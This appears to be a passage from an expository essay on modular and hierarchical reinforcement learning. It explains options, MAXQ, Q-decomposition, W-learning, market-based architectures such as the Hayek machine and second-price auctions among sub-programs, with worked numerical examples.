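If interrupting never hurts, the arbiter might as well reconsider at every step. No option would then be guaranteed control for more than one step, and the options would be more like advisers than programs in charge. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of learning, describes how turns can disappear altogether. If an agent learns its options rather than being given them, and may interrupt them freely, it can learn to stop every option after a single step.

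Longer turns reduce the time spent deliberating, since an agent that follows an option for fifty steps decides only once in that period. But the agent may persist with an option that has become a bad idea. The theorem doesn't account for the time spent deliberating. For a machine with limited time, the best interval between checks depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how long it takes to decide. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality takes this sort of tradeoff into account.

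### What the options leave out

The arbiter can only choose among the options it has. Another of the 1999 experiments used a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. Each room had two options, one for walking to each of its doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, the agent could plan room by room, and it had accurate values for every square after two rounds of calculation. With single moves, accurate values spread by only one square per round.

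Then the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room. The doorway options lead only to doorways, so an agent with no other options could reach the goal only by chance, on its way to a doorway. Its arbiter still chose the best available option every time, so the agent did nothing wrong in terms of expected utility, but it had too few options to choose from.

Letting the agent choose single moves as well solves the problem, because an agent that can choose every move can do anything that longer options allow. Longer options therefore never raise the highest reward an agent could get in principle. They can help it find a good plan sooner, but not always, because extra options also take time to consider. With no sub-programs longer than a single move, the four-room agent could still get the same highest reward, but it would take longer to find a good plan.

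In a large world, though, speed may determine whether the agent finds a good plan at all. Klissarov and colleagues describe the usual trade-off as giving up some performance to learn from less experience. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn how to move its arm each time, but the skill may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push.

A better remedy might be for the agent to develop its own options. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that learned to predict the next action of simulated agents visiting colored locations in a certain order. The networks were given no labels for the agents' goals, but their internal activity came to represent which location an agent was heading for. The researchers then added a second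 network, which learned to steer the first toward one location for a while and then switch to another. The combined system learned tasks that had longer sequences in new orders and a reward only at the end, where the standard training method failed. The simulated worlds were simple and built out of subgoals, which favors the method, but the results show that a single network trained only to predict the next action can contain something like options.

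Sutton's more ambitious design, outlined in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, is an agent that keeps setting itself new subtasks, learns an option for each, learns to predict what the option does, and plans with those predictions. Sutton said in May 2026 there were no large-scale examples yet, mainly because networks can't reliably keep learning without losing what they learned before, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

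### When every part does its job and the whole does not

So far the options have been on one level, with an arbiter above them. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, let sub-programs call other sub-programs, as Minsky's Builder does. In Dietterich's main example, a simulated taxi fetches a passenger and takes them somewhere. The top program calls Get and then Put, and each of these calls Navigate. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every action and 20 for delivering the passenger.

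Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from there. Navigate's move contributes −1, and picking up the passenger contributes another −1. The rest of the job contributes 12, which is 20 minus seven moves and one action to put the passenger down, so the total is 10. Dietterich's method learns and stores this sum in pieces, one for each level. Navigate then doesn't depend on whether the taxi is occupied, and the agent has to learn it only once for both Get and Put.

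Dietterich distinguishes two standards for how well a set of sub-programs does its work. The set is hierarchically optimal if it earns as much reward as any behavior the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each sub-program does its own subtask as well as possible, given how the sub-programs below it behave.

The best choice for a sub-program can be worse for the whole agent. In one example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms, its goal is in the right room, and each move reduces its reward by 1. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from just outside the upper door and 6 moves from just outside the lower door. A sub-program called Exit has control until the robot leaves the left room, and it treats both doors as equally good. If the robot can get out through the lower door in 2 moves or the upper door in 4, Exit takes the lower door. The whole trip then takes 8 moves,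 but it would have taken 6 through the upper door.

Exit and the sub-program that walked from the door to the goal both did their own tasks perfectly. This makes the agent recursively optimal, but not hierarchically optimal. No sub-program had a longer trip as its goal, but the agent wasted two moves because Exit's task leaves out what happens after the robot leaves the room.

The remedy is to give Exit a value for each door, −2 for the upper one and −6 for the lower one. Leaving by the upper door then scores −4 − 2 = −6 and leaving by the lower door scores −2 − 6 = −8, so Exit chooses the upper door. But finding those values requires solving the rest of the problem first. Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because a sub-program that ignores its context can be learned once and used anywhere. A taxi agent that needed a separate Navigate for every kind of trip would lose most of that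 benefit. The trade seems reasonable when the subtasks are well chosen.

Badly chosen subtasks can waste far more than two moves. Suppose the robot can also walk back into the left room, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which Dietterich calls a very natural definition. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, Exit sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever. Like X and Y with their coins, each sub-program undoes the other's work and leaves the agent worse off. The designer can prevent this in this case by letting the second subtask end only at the goal.

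Another approach includes the agent's main reward in each subtask. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an option learns to maximize that reward plus a bonus for stopping in a particular kind of state. The larger the bonus, the more the option favors reaching that state over the agent's reward. With a very large bonus, it takes almost the shortest path there, however much reward the agent loses on the way. With a smaller bonus, it also takes those losses into account. In a test with two rooms, the agent planned much faster with such options than with shortest-path ones.

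## A learning agent whose sub-programs each have a reward of their own

The agent's main reward can settle any conflict between two options. But many robots have no obvious main reward, only several jobs. A household robot might have one sub-program that earns reward for clean floors and another for a charged battery. The arbiter then has to combine these subagents' preferences into one series of actions.

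Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple arbiter for this. Each subagent learns and reports how much of its own reward to expect from each action, with later rewards discounted as before. The arbiter adds up the subagents' numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest total. With this arbiter, the delivery robot would again choose the mixed plan, dropping off one parcel on the way to the charger. If each subagent had reported only the plan with the most reward for itself, the mixed plan would not have been among the arbiter's options.

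### When every subagent expects to be obeyed

An action's value depends on what the agent does afterward. Q-learning, a common learning method, estimates this value as if the agent will take the best action at every later step. Each subagent therefore estimates values as if the arbiter will always choose the action that is best by that subagent's own reward from the next step on, which can't be true for all of them when their best actions differ.

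Suppose an agent can go Left, go Right or Stay. Left gives subagent A a reward of 1, Right gives subagent B a reward of 1, and either move ends the task. Stay changes nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A values Stay at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will go Left on the next turn and collect A's reward of 1 a step late. B assumes the agent will go Right. The arbiter adds their values together and chooses Stay. Nothing has changed on the next turn, so it chooses Stay again, and the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

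Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the agent gets stuck. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂ and the discount is γ, Stay scores γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent is stuck whenever that is more than either reward alone. For equal rewards, any discount above 0.5 is enough. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey could settle its tie by tossing a coin, but that wouldn't help this agent, because Stay scores higher than every other action.

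The same thing can happen without a Stay action. Suppose an agent is in a grid with a wall to the south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions, with one subagent per fruit. Moving toward one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount of 0.9, a step toward a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358, while bumping into the wall scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall indefinitely.

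Laroche and colleagues observed this in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions, a subagent for each, and two ghosts that move at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because subagents that give little weight to future rewards assign little value to staying put. But when the researchers added a little random noise to the rewards, these subagents could no longer detect distant fruit.

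### Learning from what the arbiter does

A better remedy is a learning method called Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually does next. In the example, A and B both start by valuing Stay at 0.9. The agent stays, and its next action is Stay again, not the move on which each subagent's value was based. Both values for Stay therefore fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a total of 1.62. After six such corrections the total is about 0.96, which is below 1, so the agent moves.

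Suppose it breaks the tie in favor of Left. From then on, A values Stay at 0.9, since Left would follow, but B values it at 0. The total for Stay is 0.9, and the agent goes Left at once. B gets no reward and has learned to expect none. The agent still earns 1, the most any agent could earn here.

Russell and Zimdars found that this works in general: subagents that learn by Sarsa give the whole agent the best possible behavior, and subagents that learn by Q-learning don't. The proof that Laroche and colleagues give for their own version is short. If every subagent values actions by what the arbiter will really do next, the totals satisfy

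Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the sum of all the subagents' rewards and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. A single learner with reward r would have to satisfy exactly the same equation, and the equation has only one solution. The agent is therefore an expected-utility maximizer, and its utility is the discounted sum of everybody's rewards, although none of its parts wants that sum. With Q-learning, each subagent takes its own maximum before the arbiter adds, and a sum of separate maxima is too high wherever the subagents disagree.

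The proof assumes that every subagent sees the full state of the world. A subagent that sees only its own fruit can't predict where the agent will go next, but most of the savings from splitting up a task come from letting subagents ignore parts of the state. In Pac-Boy, the agent learned to play nearly perfectly at a discount of 0.9 even though its subagents had this narrow view. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applies the idea to collision avoidance in a self-driving car, notes that adding up separately learned values has worked well in practice despite the lack of a guarantee.

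The sum also needs a common unit, and learning doesn't produce one. If the designer doubles B's reward, the agent goes Right. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an unimportant subagent with large enough rewards can overrule an important one. The agent is still rational by the standard of expected utility theory, even if the weights are poorly chosen.

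### Control for the subagent with the most to lose

An older method gives control to one subagent at a time. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, let each subagent propose its favorite action together with a weight W, and the subagent with the highest weight gets its way. The weight is an estimate of what the subagent loses when another one is in control. After each step, every subagent that wasn't obeyed moves its weight toward

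Q(s, a) − [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ].

Q(s, a) is the value the subagent expected from its own proposed action a. The term in brackets is what it got instead, which is the reward r it received from another subagent's action plus the value of the best action b in the resulting state s′. The winner's weight is not updated. The winner loses nothing, because its own action is taken, so updates would pull its weight toward zero until a rival took over, and the contest would never end.

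Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. One subagent values them at 1.1 and 1, and the other values them at 0 and 0.9. If the highest value won, the first subagent would get 1.1 and the second would get nothing. Under W-learning the second subagent wins, because it would lose 0.9 if it didn't get its preferred action, while the first would lose only 0.1. Together they get 1.9 instead of 1.1.

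An arbiter that added the values would have made the same choice, but the two rules can choose different actions. W-learning is meant to keep the largest single loss small, which Humphrys calls minimizing the worst unhappiness. Suppose one subagent would lose 1 if the agent went right, and two others would lose 0.6 each if it went left. Under W-learning the agent goes left, because the largest single loss is then 0.6 instead of 1. If the arbiter added the values, the agent would go right, because the total loss would be 1 instead of 1.2. W-learning therefore protects a lone subagent with a lot at stake, but it never adds up small losses. It also can't find the delivery robot's mixed plan, since neither subagent would propose it.

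The rule can even produce circular preferences. Imagine three subagents that value three drinks as follows.

| Drink | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cocoa | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Between tea and coffee, subagent 1 would lose 2 by not getting tea, and the others would lose only 1 each by not getting coffee, so the agent takes tea. By the same reasoning it takes coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. If it treats each offer as a separate choice, a dealer can keep charging it to swap one drink for another, as with Alex and the three computers. An arbiter that adds up the subagents' values can't have circular preferences like these, because each drink has the same total whichever drink it is compared with (here all three total 6).

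Another problem is that W-learning assumes the subagent will be obeyed from the next step on, because the bracket in the formula contains the subagent's best next action. This doesn't trap the agent in the Left, Right and Stay example, because neither subagent proposes staying. But suppose one subagent is a single move away from a reward of 1, while a rival proposes standing still. The first subagent's apparent loss from each missed turn is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A rival with a weight of 0.2 could therefore keep it waiting forever, and the waiting subagent's weight would never reflect the loss of the whole reward.

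Humphrys tested several arbiters on a simulated house robot that had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. The robot earned points toward an overall score, such as 5 for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt.

| Controller | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written list of priorities | 8.612 |
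| Eight subagents, W-learning | 13.446 |
| Five subagents, learned switch | 13.641 |
| Eight subagents, highest value wins | 15.313 |

The crude rule that lost in the two-action example performed best in this experiment. Humphrys attributes this to the house having few conflicts of that kind. If two actions are about equally good for one subagent, they are usually moves in similar directions, so they are about equally good for the other subagents too. In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys still expected a method of the W-learning type to be the better strategy in general, but this experiment does not support that.

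The gap between the single learner and the rest is also less impressive than it looks. For both eight-subagent versions, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the best sizes of the subagents' rewards, judging each candidate by the overall score. He tuned the single learner's network and training somewhat, but ran no such search for it. W-learning has a clearer advantage in memory, since it needed about 1,600 stored numbers, while the version with the learned switch needed 9.6 million.

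### Keeping four needs in balance

A more recent experiment gave the single learner a better chance. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal with four bodily needs, such as water and sugar, on a grid with a different resource concentrated around each corner. Each need has a level that starts at 0.5, should be at 5, and falls by 0.004 every step. When the animal moves, each level rises by the amount of the matching resource at its new location. Staying in one corner satisfies one need while the other three levels fall. The animal sees the squares around it and its own four levels, and it has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

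The single-network agent gets one reward for bringing all four levels closer to their targets. The modular agent has four networks, each with a reward for only one level, and an arbiter that adds their values as in Q-decomposition. The measure of success is the total distance of the four levels from their targets, averaged over the second half of the run.

In one test, the researchers varied how long the agents made random moves to explore at the start. The single network did better with more exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well with almost no exploration as with more, and even then it matched or beat the best single networks. In another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20 halfway through the run, a value neither agent had met before. The single network's control of the other three levels broke down and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent performed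 much as before.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), published by the same researchers in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, extended this work using a variety of environments, including ones that changed over time. The modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better with change. They also kept their levels in balance as the number of needs grew.

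Part of the explanation is that when one subagent exploits what it knows, the others get to explore. When the thirst subagent wins control, the animal walks to the water, and the sugar subagent learns about places it would never have chosen to visit. Nothing similar pushes a single network out of a tolerable routine, so the designer has to add random moves.

The researchers also credit more efficient representation, and the fruit-collecting work supports this directly. Laroche and colleagues trained networks of the same size on 1,000 examples from a small grid with five fruits. Some networks had to learn the value of the best route through all the fruits, while others had to learn only a value based on the distance to each fruit separately. The best route is the better guide in theory, but the separate values were so much easier to learn that the networks using them collected fruit better.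 Splitting the output into one number per fruit sped up learning further.

With limited experience, an agent whose subagents all wrongly expect to be in charge can do better than an agent whose goal is exactly right but too hard to learn. Russell and Subramanian made this kind of argument for bounded optimality.

### Was the comparison fair to the single network?

Both of Dulberg and colleagues' agents had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers. The comparison favored the single network in one way, because the researchers chose the discount that suited it best, 0.5, and used the same discount for the modular agent.

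But a low discount factor may also have helped the modular agent. Its subagents use Q-learning, which calculates each subagent's values as if the agent will always follow that subagent's choices. A discount factor of 0.5 keeps the resulting error small. At 0.9, the animal might have hesitated in the middle of the grid like Pac-Boy.

The rewards are a bigger concern, because the subagents and the single network have different goals. If d is the distance of a level from its target, a subagent's reward is the amount by which d² falls. The single network's reward is the amount by which √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴) falls. By the measure of success, an animal with one level off by 4 is doing better than an animal with all four levels off by 2 (4 against 8, where lower is better). The subagents' squares add up to 16 in both cases. The single network's formula gives 16 for the first animal and 8 for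 the second, so it rewards a change from the better condition to the worse one.

The formula matters even more in the test with the fixed level. A level stuck at 20 is off by 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the root. Suppose another level improves from 2 away to 1 away while the remaining two are on target. With the stuck level on target instead, the single network would earn a reward of 3 for this improvement. With that level stuck at 20, it earns about 0.03. The subagent in charge of the improving level earns 3 in both cases. Some of the single network's collapse may therefore be due to its reward rather than to its being a single network. A better comparison would use a single network whose reward was the sum of the four subagents' rewards.

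The exploration result is harder to explain away like this, and it is probably the strongest part of the case for separate subagents.

### Newer modular learners

Later research has mostly gone in the same direction, though the studies are small and add some complications. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller whose modules compete while it navigates around a predator. It had the best average performance of the designs tested, but the averages come from only three and six training runs. During training, control became concentrated almost entirely in one module at a time, so the modules learned to take turns. The paper also notes that switching decisively doesn't guarantee switching at the right moment.

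*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) changed the reward in simulated robot swarms from one that reflects each robot's effect on the group to a purely selfish one. The modular learners performed as well as before, but the standard learner did dramatically worse. The researchers say they can't yet explain why.

In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, Jang and Kim (2025) combined five programs that shared a reward but learned in different ways, and gave more weight to whichever had recently made the smallest prediction errors. They tested the combination on 26 Atari games in which the goal and the amount of randomness changed every 200,000 steps. It won 50.5 percent of the comparisons, and the runner-up won 22.6 percent. But a program can learn badly from experience that other programs generated, a problem earlier researchers called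 the "curse of diversity", so Jang and Kim steered each program toward its own experience. Dulberg and colleagues, by contrast, see the experience that other subagents generate as the main benefit of having them. Both can be true, since this experience can show an agent situations it wouldn't have reached alone but can also leave a program with too little practice in its own choices. Nobody seems to have measured when the harm outweighs the benefit.

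There is also disagreement about whether the results count against the idea of a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the experiments with bodily needs as support for keeping an organism's objectives separate. It also concedes that having several drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can merge them, and weights that change with circumstances can count as part of the state. The modular animal fits this concession better than it fits the case for separate objectives, because its arbiter adds four values with equal, fixed weights. If its subagents saw the full state and learned by Sarsa, it would be maximizing one sum.

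## Programs that bid for the right to act

The simulated animal's arbiter added up its subagents' values, using weights that the researchers had fixed. In another family of designs, sub-programs buy control from one another, and prices replace the fixed weights. These designs began as a way to work out which earlier actions deserve credit when an agent earns a reward only at the end of a long series of actions.

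*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) proposes using payments to decide which programs act. Holland's agent consists of many simple rules that respond to messages by posting new ones, some of which make the agent act. Each rule has a strength, like a bank balance, and bids a fraction of it for the right to post its message. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and one step later it collects bids from the rules it triggers. A rule with a strength of 80 that bids a quarter of it pays 20, so it must get back at least 20 on average to maintain that strength. When a reward arrives, all the rules active at that moment share it. The money then moves backward from each rule to the rules that triggered it, as buckets of water pass along a line of people at a fire.

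No rule needs a record of what happened long ago, but learning is slow. The reward moves back only about one step each time the agent repeats the sequence, so it takes about twenty repetitions to reach a rule twenty steps from the end. Holland's remedy was a rule that stays active throughout a long activity, such as going home. This rule is still active when the reward arrives, so the next time the agent goes home, it can pass some of that reward to the rule that started the trip.

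Sharing the reward also let a rule gain just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Systems of this kind rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

### The Hayek machine

In 1996 Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, described a learning system with stricter rules of ownership. Its name, Hayek, refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested a more powerful version, which runs a series of auctions:

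1. Each program works out what it would do in the current situation and estimates the value of the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and takes control.
3. It carries out its actions, often a dozen or more, and collects any reward.
4. The winner of the next auction pays it in turn.

A rich program creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. The machine deletes any program whose money falls below its starting capital. The first programs are random code, and none has to be designed to seek money, because deletion leaves only the programs that earn it.

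At every moment one program owns the right to act. It never has to sell, because it can outbid every other program and pay itself. Payments between programs don't change the total amount of money, so if the other programs accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can get rich only by increasing what the whole agent earns from the world.

Baum and Durdanovic tried this on three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the machine had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and got a reward only for a perfect copy. The others were Rubik's cube and Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out.

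| Task | Best results |
|---|---|
| Blocks, with a built-in count of correct blocks | Nearly all 100-block stacks, and almost 90 percent of 200-block stacks in one run |
| Blocks, without the count | Stacks of about 50 blocks |
| Rubik's cube | 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, 40 percent with 30 |
| Rush Hour | 15 of 40 puzzles over all runs, at most 9 in any one run |

A neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained on an easier version of the block problem never managed more than 8 blocks, even with the built-in count. On the tallest stacks, hundreds of Hayek's programs acted in sequence. They had divided up the work without anyone planning it. A few cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand competed to add correct ones, and others declared the job finished.

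The bids also came to reflect how close the agent was to a solution. In one Rush Hour puzzle with a reward of 13, the five winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, although nobody had specified the value of any intermediate position. The last two bids were slightly too high.

On Rubik's cube, the machine stopped improving after a few days. As more of the cube is solved, further progress requires longer sequences of moves that leave the solved part intact, and random mutation rarely produces them. An auction can only choose among existing programs, just as the arbiter in the four-room experiment could only choose among its options.

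The results were also hard to repeat. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version. Baum and Durdanovic had reported five programs for it that together solve block problems of any height. When Kwee's team installed those five programs by hand, the machine built stacks of 30, but when it had to find its own programs, it typically got stuck at a height of about 5. It did learn a small maze in which it had to remember one bit of information, and ended up with just eight programs.

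### Why pay the second-highest bid?

Baum had observed that a program's best bid should equal the value, for the whole task, of giving it control. But a winner that pays its own bid has a reason to bid less. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this payment rule with a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

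If the highest bidder wins control and pays the second-highest bid, a program can never do better than to bid what control is worth to it, whatever the others bid. Suppose control is worth 7 to a program. If the highest rival bid is 5, every bid above 5 wins at a price of 5, so bidding 7 does as well as anything else. If the highest rival bid is 9, winning would mean paying 9 for something worth 7, so the program does better to bid 7 and lose.

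What control is worth depends on the reward and on the resale price. The winner's profit is

r + γ · b₁(s′) − b₂(s),

where r is the reward for its action, b₁(s′) is the highest bid for control in the next state s′, and b₂(s) is the second-highest bid in the current state s. The discount γ works as it did for options. Programs that lose the auction get nothing and pay nothing.

Let Q(s, i) be the value of giving program i control in state s if the agent makes the best choices from then on. Chang and colleagues proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every program to bid its Q, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own bids. The highest bidder is then the program with the highest Q, so the agent always makes the choice that maximizes its expected reward.

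For a task with a fixed last turn, the proof works backward:

- On the last turn there is nothing to resell. Control is worth only the reward, which is also the program's Q, so an honest program bids its Q.
- On the turn before, the resale price is the highest Q of the last turn. Control is worth r plus the discounted resale price, which is by definition the program's Q for that turn.
- The same argument applies to each earlier turn.

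In tasks with a last turn, the good equilibrium is also the only one left after repeatedly ruling out bids that can do worse than some other bid and never do better. For tasks without a last turn, the theorem establishes only that the good equilibrium exists.

An agent in this equilibrium is an expected-utility maximizer, although each of its programs bids based only on its own profit from a single turn. This works because all the money comes from one reward. With several rewards, someone would have to set the rate at which each converts into money.

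### A door worth 10

In a task with two turns and no discounting, program A can bring the agent to a door on the first turn, and program B can then open it for a reward of 10. Program C can instead end the task on the first turn for a reward of 5. The best plan is to run A and then B.

Suppose B has an identical rival. Both bid 10 for the second turn, so the price is 10 and A receives 10. A can therefore bid up to 10 for the first turn, which beats C's 5, and the agent earns 10.

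Suppose instead that B has no such rival, and the next-highest bid for the second turn is only 2. B still bids 10 but pays 2. If A receives what B pays, reaching the door is worth only 2 to A, so A loses the first turn to C and the agent earns 5. That is 5 less than it could have earned, because no program competed with B, even though every program bid honestly and all the money was accounted for.

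Here is what happens without the rival under three different payment rules:

| Payment rule | B bids | B pays | A receives | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | Just over 2 | Just over 2 | Just over 2 | 5 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid, seller gets that payment | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid, seller gets highest bid | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The formula above follows the last of these rules. It leads to the best choice here, but B pays only 2 of the 10 that A receives, and no one pays the other 8. This also makes the price unreliable, because B could bid 1,000 and still pay only 2. A would then expect 1,000 for reaching the door and would outbid C even if C could earn the agent 50. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

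Their solution gives every program a clone that can do the same thing. In the good equilibrium, the two highest bids are then equal, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

They tested this in a corridor where the agent had to move right five times to earn a reward of 0.8. Without clones, the version that conserved money learned bids close to zero, because the sale price was lower at each step further from the goal. When the seller received the highest bid, the program for going left outbid the one for going right, with or without clones. The version with clones and conserved money learned fastest.

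### Bubbles, leaks and cartels

Selfish programs together form a rational agent if they face competition, bid honestly and can get money only by earning it. In the Hayek experiments, when a program error or a subsidy for newcomers let in money from outside the system, the programs learned to collect it and stopped solving puzzles together. When a tax on computing time took too much money out, even useful programs went broke, and only essentially random ones remained. Baum and Durdanovic also tried choosing the winner by lottery, with higher bids getting better odds, but that version never solved a problem with more than six blocks.

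In a second-price auction, a program does best by bidding what control is worth to it, but programs that learn by trial and error may settle on other bids. Chang and colleagues give an example in which control is worth 1 to one program and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0 respectively. The first program wins and pays the other's bid, 0, while the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the worse program stays in control. Adding a clone of each program helps if both copies learn from the same experience, as they did in these experiments. The overbidder's clone then also bids about 100, so the winner has to pay that much and both learn to bid less.

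In the Hayek machine, a program can't bid more than it owns, so a useful program that has become poor may lose to a worse one even if its estimate is right.

Clones don't prevent collusion. B and its rival could agree that only one of them will bid for the door, which would bring the price back down to 2. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes that a single program makes alone. This cartel would fail, since A would no longer take the agent to the door. A cleverer cartel would keep the price just above 5. A would still outbid C, the agent would still earn 10, and the cartel would keep almost 5 of it. Collusion may therefore only move money between programs, but the agent loses reward whenever the cartel sets the price too low.

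Bidders can come to act somewhat like a cartel without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports experiments in which the bids of Q-learning bidders fell far when winners paid their own bids, but not in second-price auctions. To see why, suppose two bidders both value a turn at 10, both bid 2 and each win half the time, for an average profit of 4. In a second-price auction, a bidder that bids any higher wins the turn and pays the other's bid of 2, for a profit of 8. If winners pay their own bids, a higher bid improves on 4 only if it is below 6, so a bidder trying random bids is less likely to discover that it should raise its own.

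*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that this finding comes entirely from Q-learning, while bidding systems on major auction platforms mostly solve a different problem, how to spread a budget over many auctions. This matters less for auctions inside an agent, because the programs there may well be Q-learners.

### Later markets

Agents that use auctions may adapt faster when a task changes. Chang and colleagues trained one agent whose programs bid and another with a single learned arbiter, giving both the same three ready-made skills: opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue one. When the researchers moved the reward from the green square to the blue one, the bidding agent adapted much faster. In a follow-up, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), they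 changed only the last of three correct actions, and the bidding agent adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than a standard learner. They attribute this to separate feedback, which lets one program change its bids without disturbing what the others have learned.

In all these designs, the winner buys control of the whole situation for a turn. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose dividing the situation into separate goods, so that many programs could act at once, each on the goods it owns. The programs could then be simpler and more specialized. However, they assume a working method for finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods, which is often computationally intractable.

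*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses an auction to propose a definition of rationality for agents with limited computing power. For each decision, competing hypotheses bid by promising a reward. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that repeatedly overpromise run out of money. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has also made auctions part of a general theory of agency.

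In the largest recent test, *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave many programs the same language model but different instructions about when to bid and what to do. Winners pay their own bids, as in the Hayek machine, but each program's bid never changes. A new program bids slightly more than its highest rival in the first auction it can enter, so it gets to act at least once.

This can push prices toward true values without any program calculating those values. Suppose control is worth 10 and the highest bid is 6. A good newcomer enters at 6.1 and makes 3.9 per turn, another enters at 6.2, and so on. One that enters at 10.1 loses money each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within one bid increment of the true value if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep appearing. But bankruptcy doesn't necessarily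 eliminate a cartel of programs that bid too much. Payments among its members cancel out, so the cartel can survive, or even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of programs limited to short outputs averaged 43.9 percent correct, below the 51.9 percent that the same small model scored working alone without that limit. In its best run, the population improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent. On financial research questions, the population averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for a single agent with access to all the tools.

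The auction seems to account for more than half of that 7.5-point lead, since the average fell to 48.0 percent without it. But that drop is less than one question on a 20-question test. When the researchers instead stopped replacing failed programs with corrected versions, the average fell to 26.0 percent.

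## Human motives as subselves: the loss-aversion experiments

In the designs so far, an engineer chose the sub-programs and the rules for sharing control. In one theory of human psychology, natural selection produced both. The social psychologist Douglas Kenrick, the marketing researcher Vladas Griskevicius and their colleagues hold that everyone has several subagents, which they call subselves. Each is adapted to a problem that human ancestors faced again and again. There are seven:

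- Self-protection: staying safe from dangerous people.
- Disease avoidance: keeping away from infection.
- Affiliation: making friends and allies.
- Status: gaining respect and rank.
- Mate acquisition: attracting a partner.
- Mate retention: keeping a partner.
- Kin care: looking after children and other relatives.

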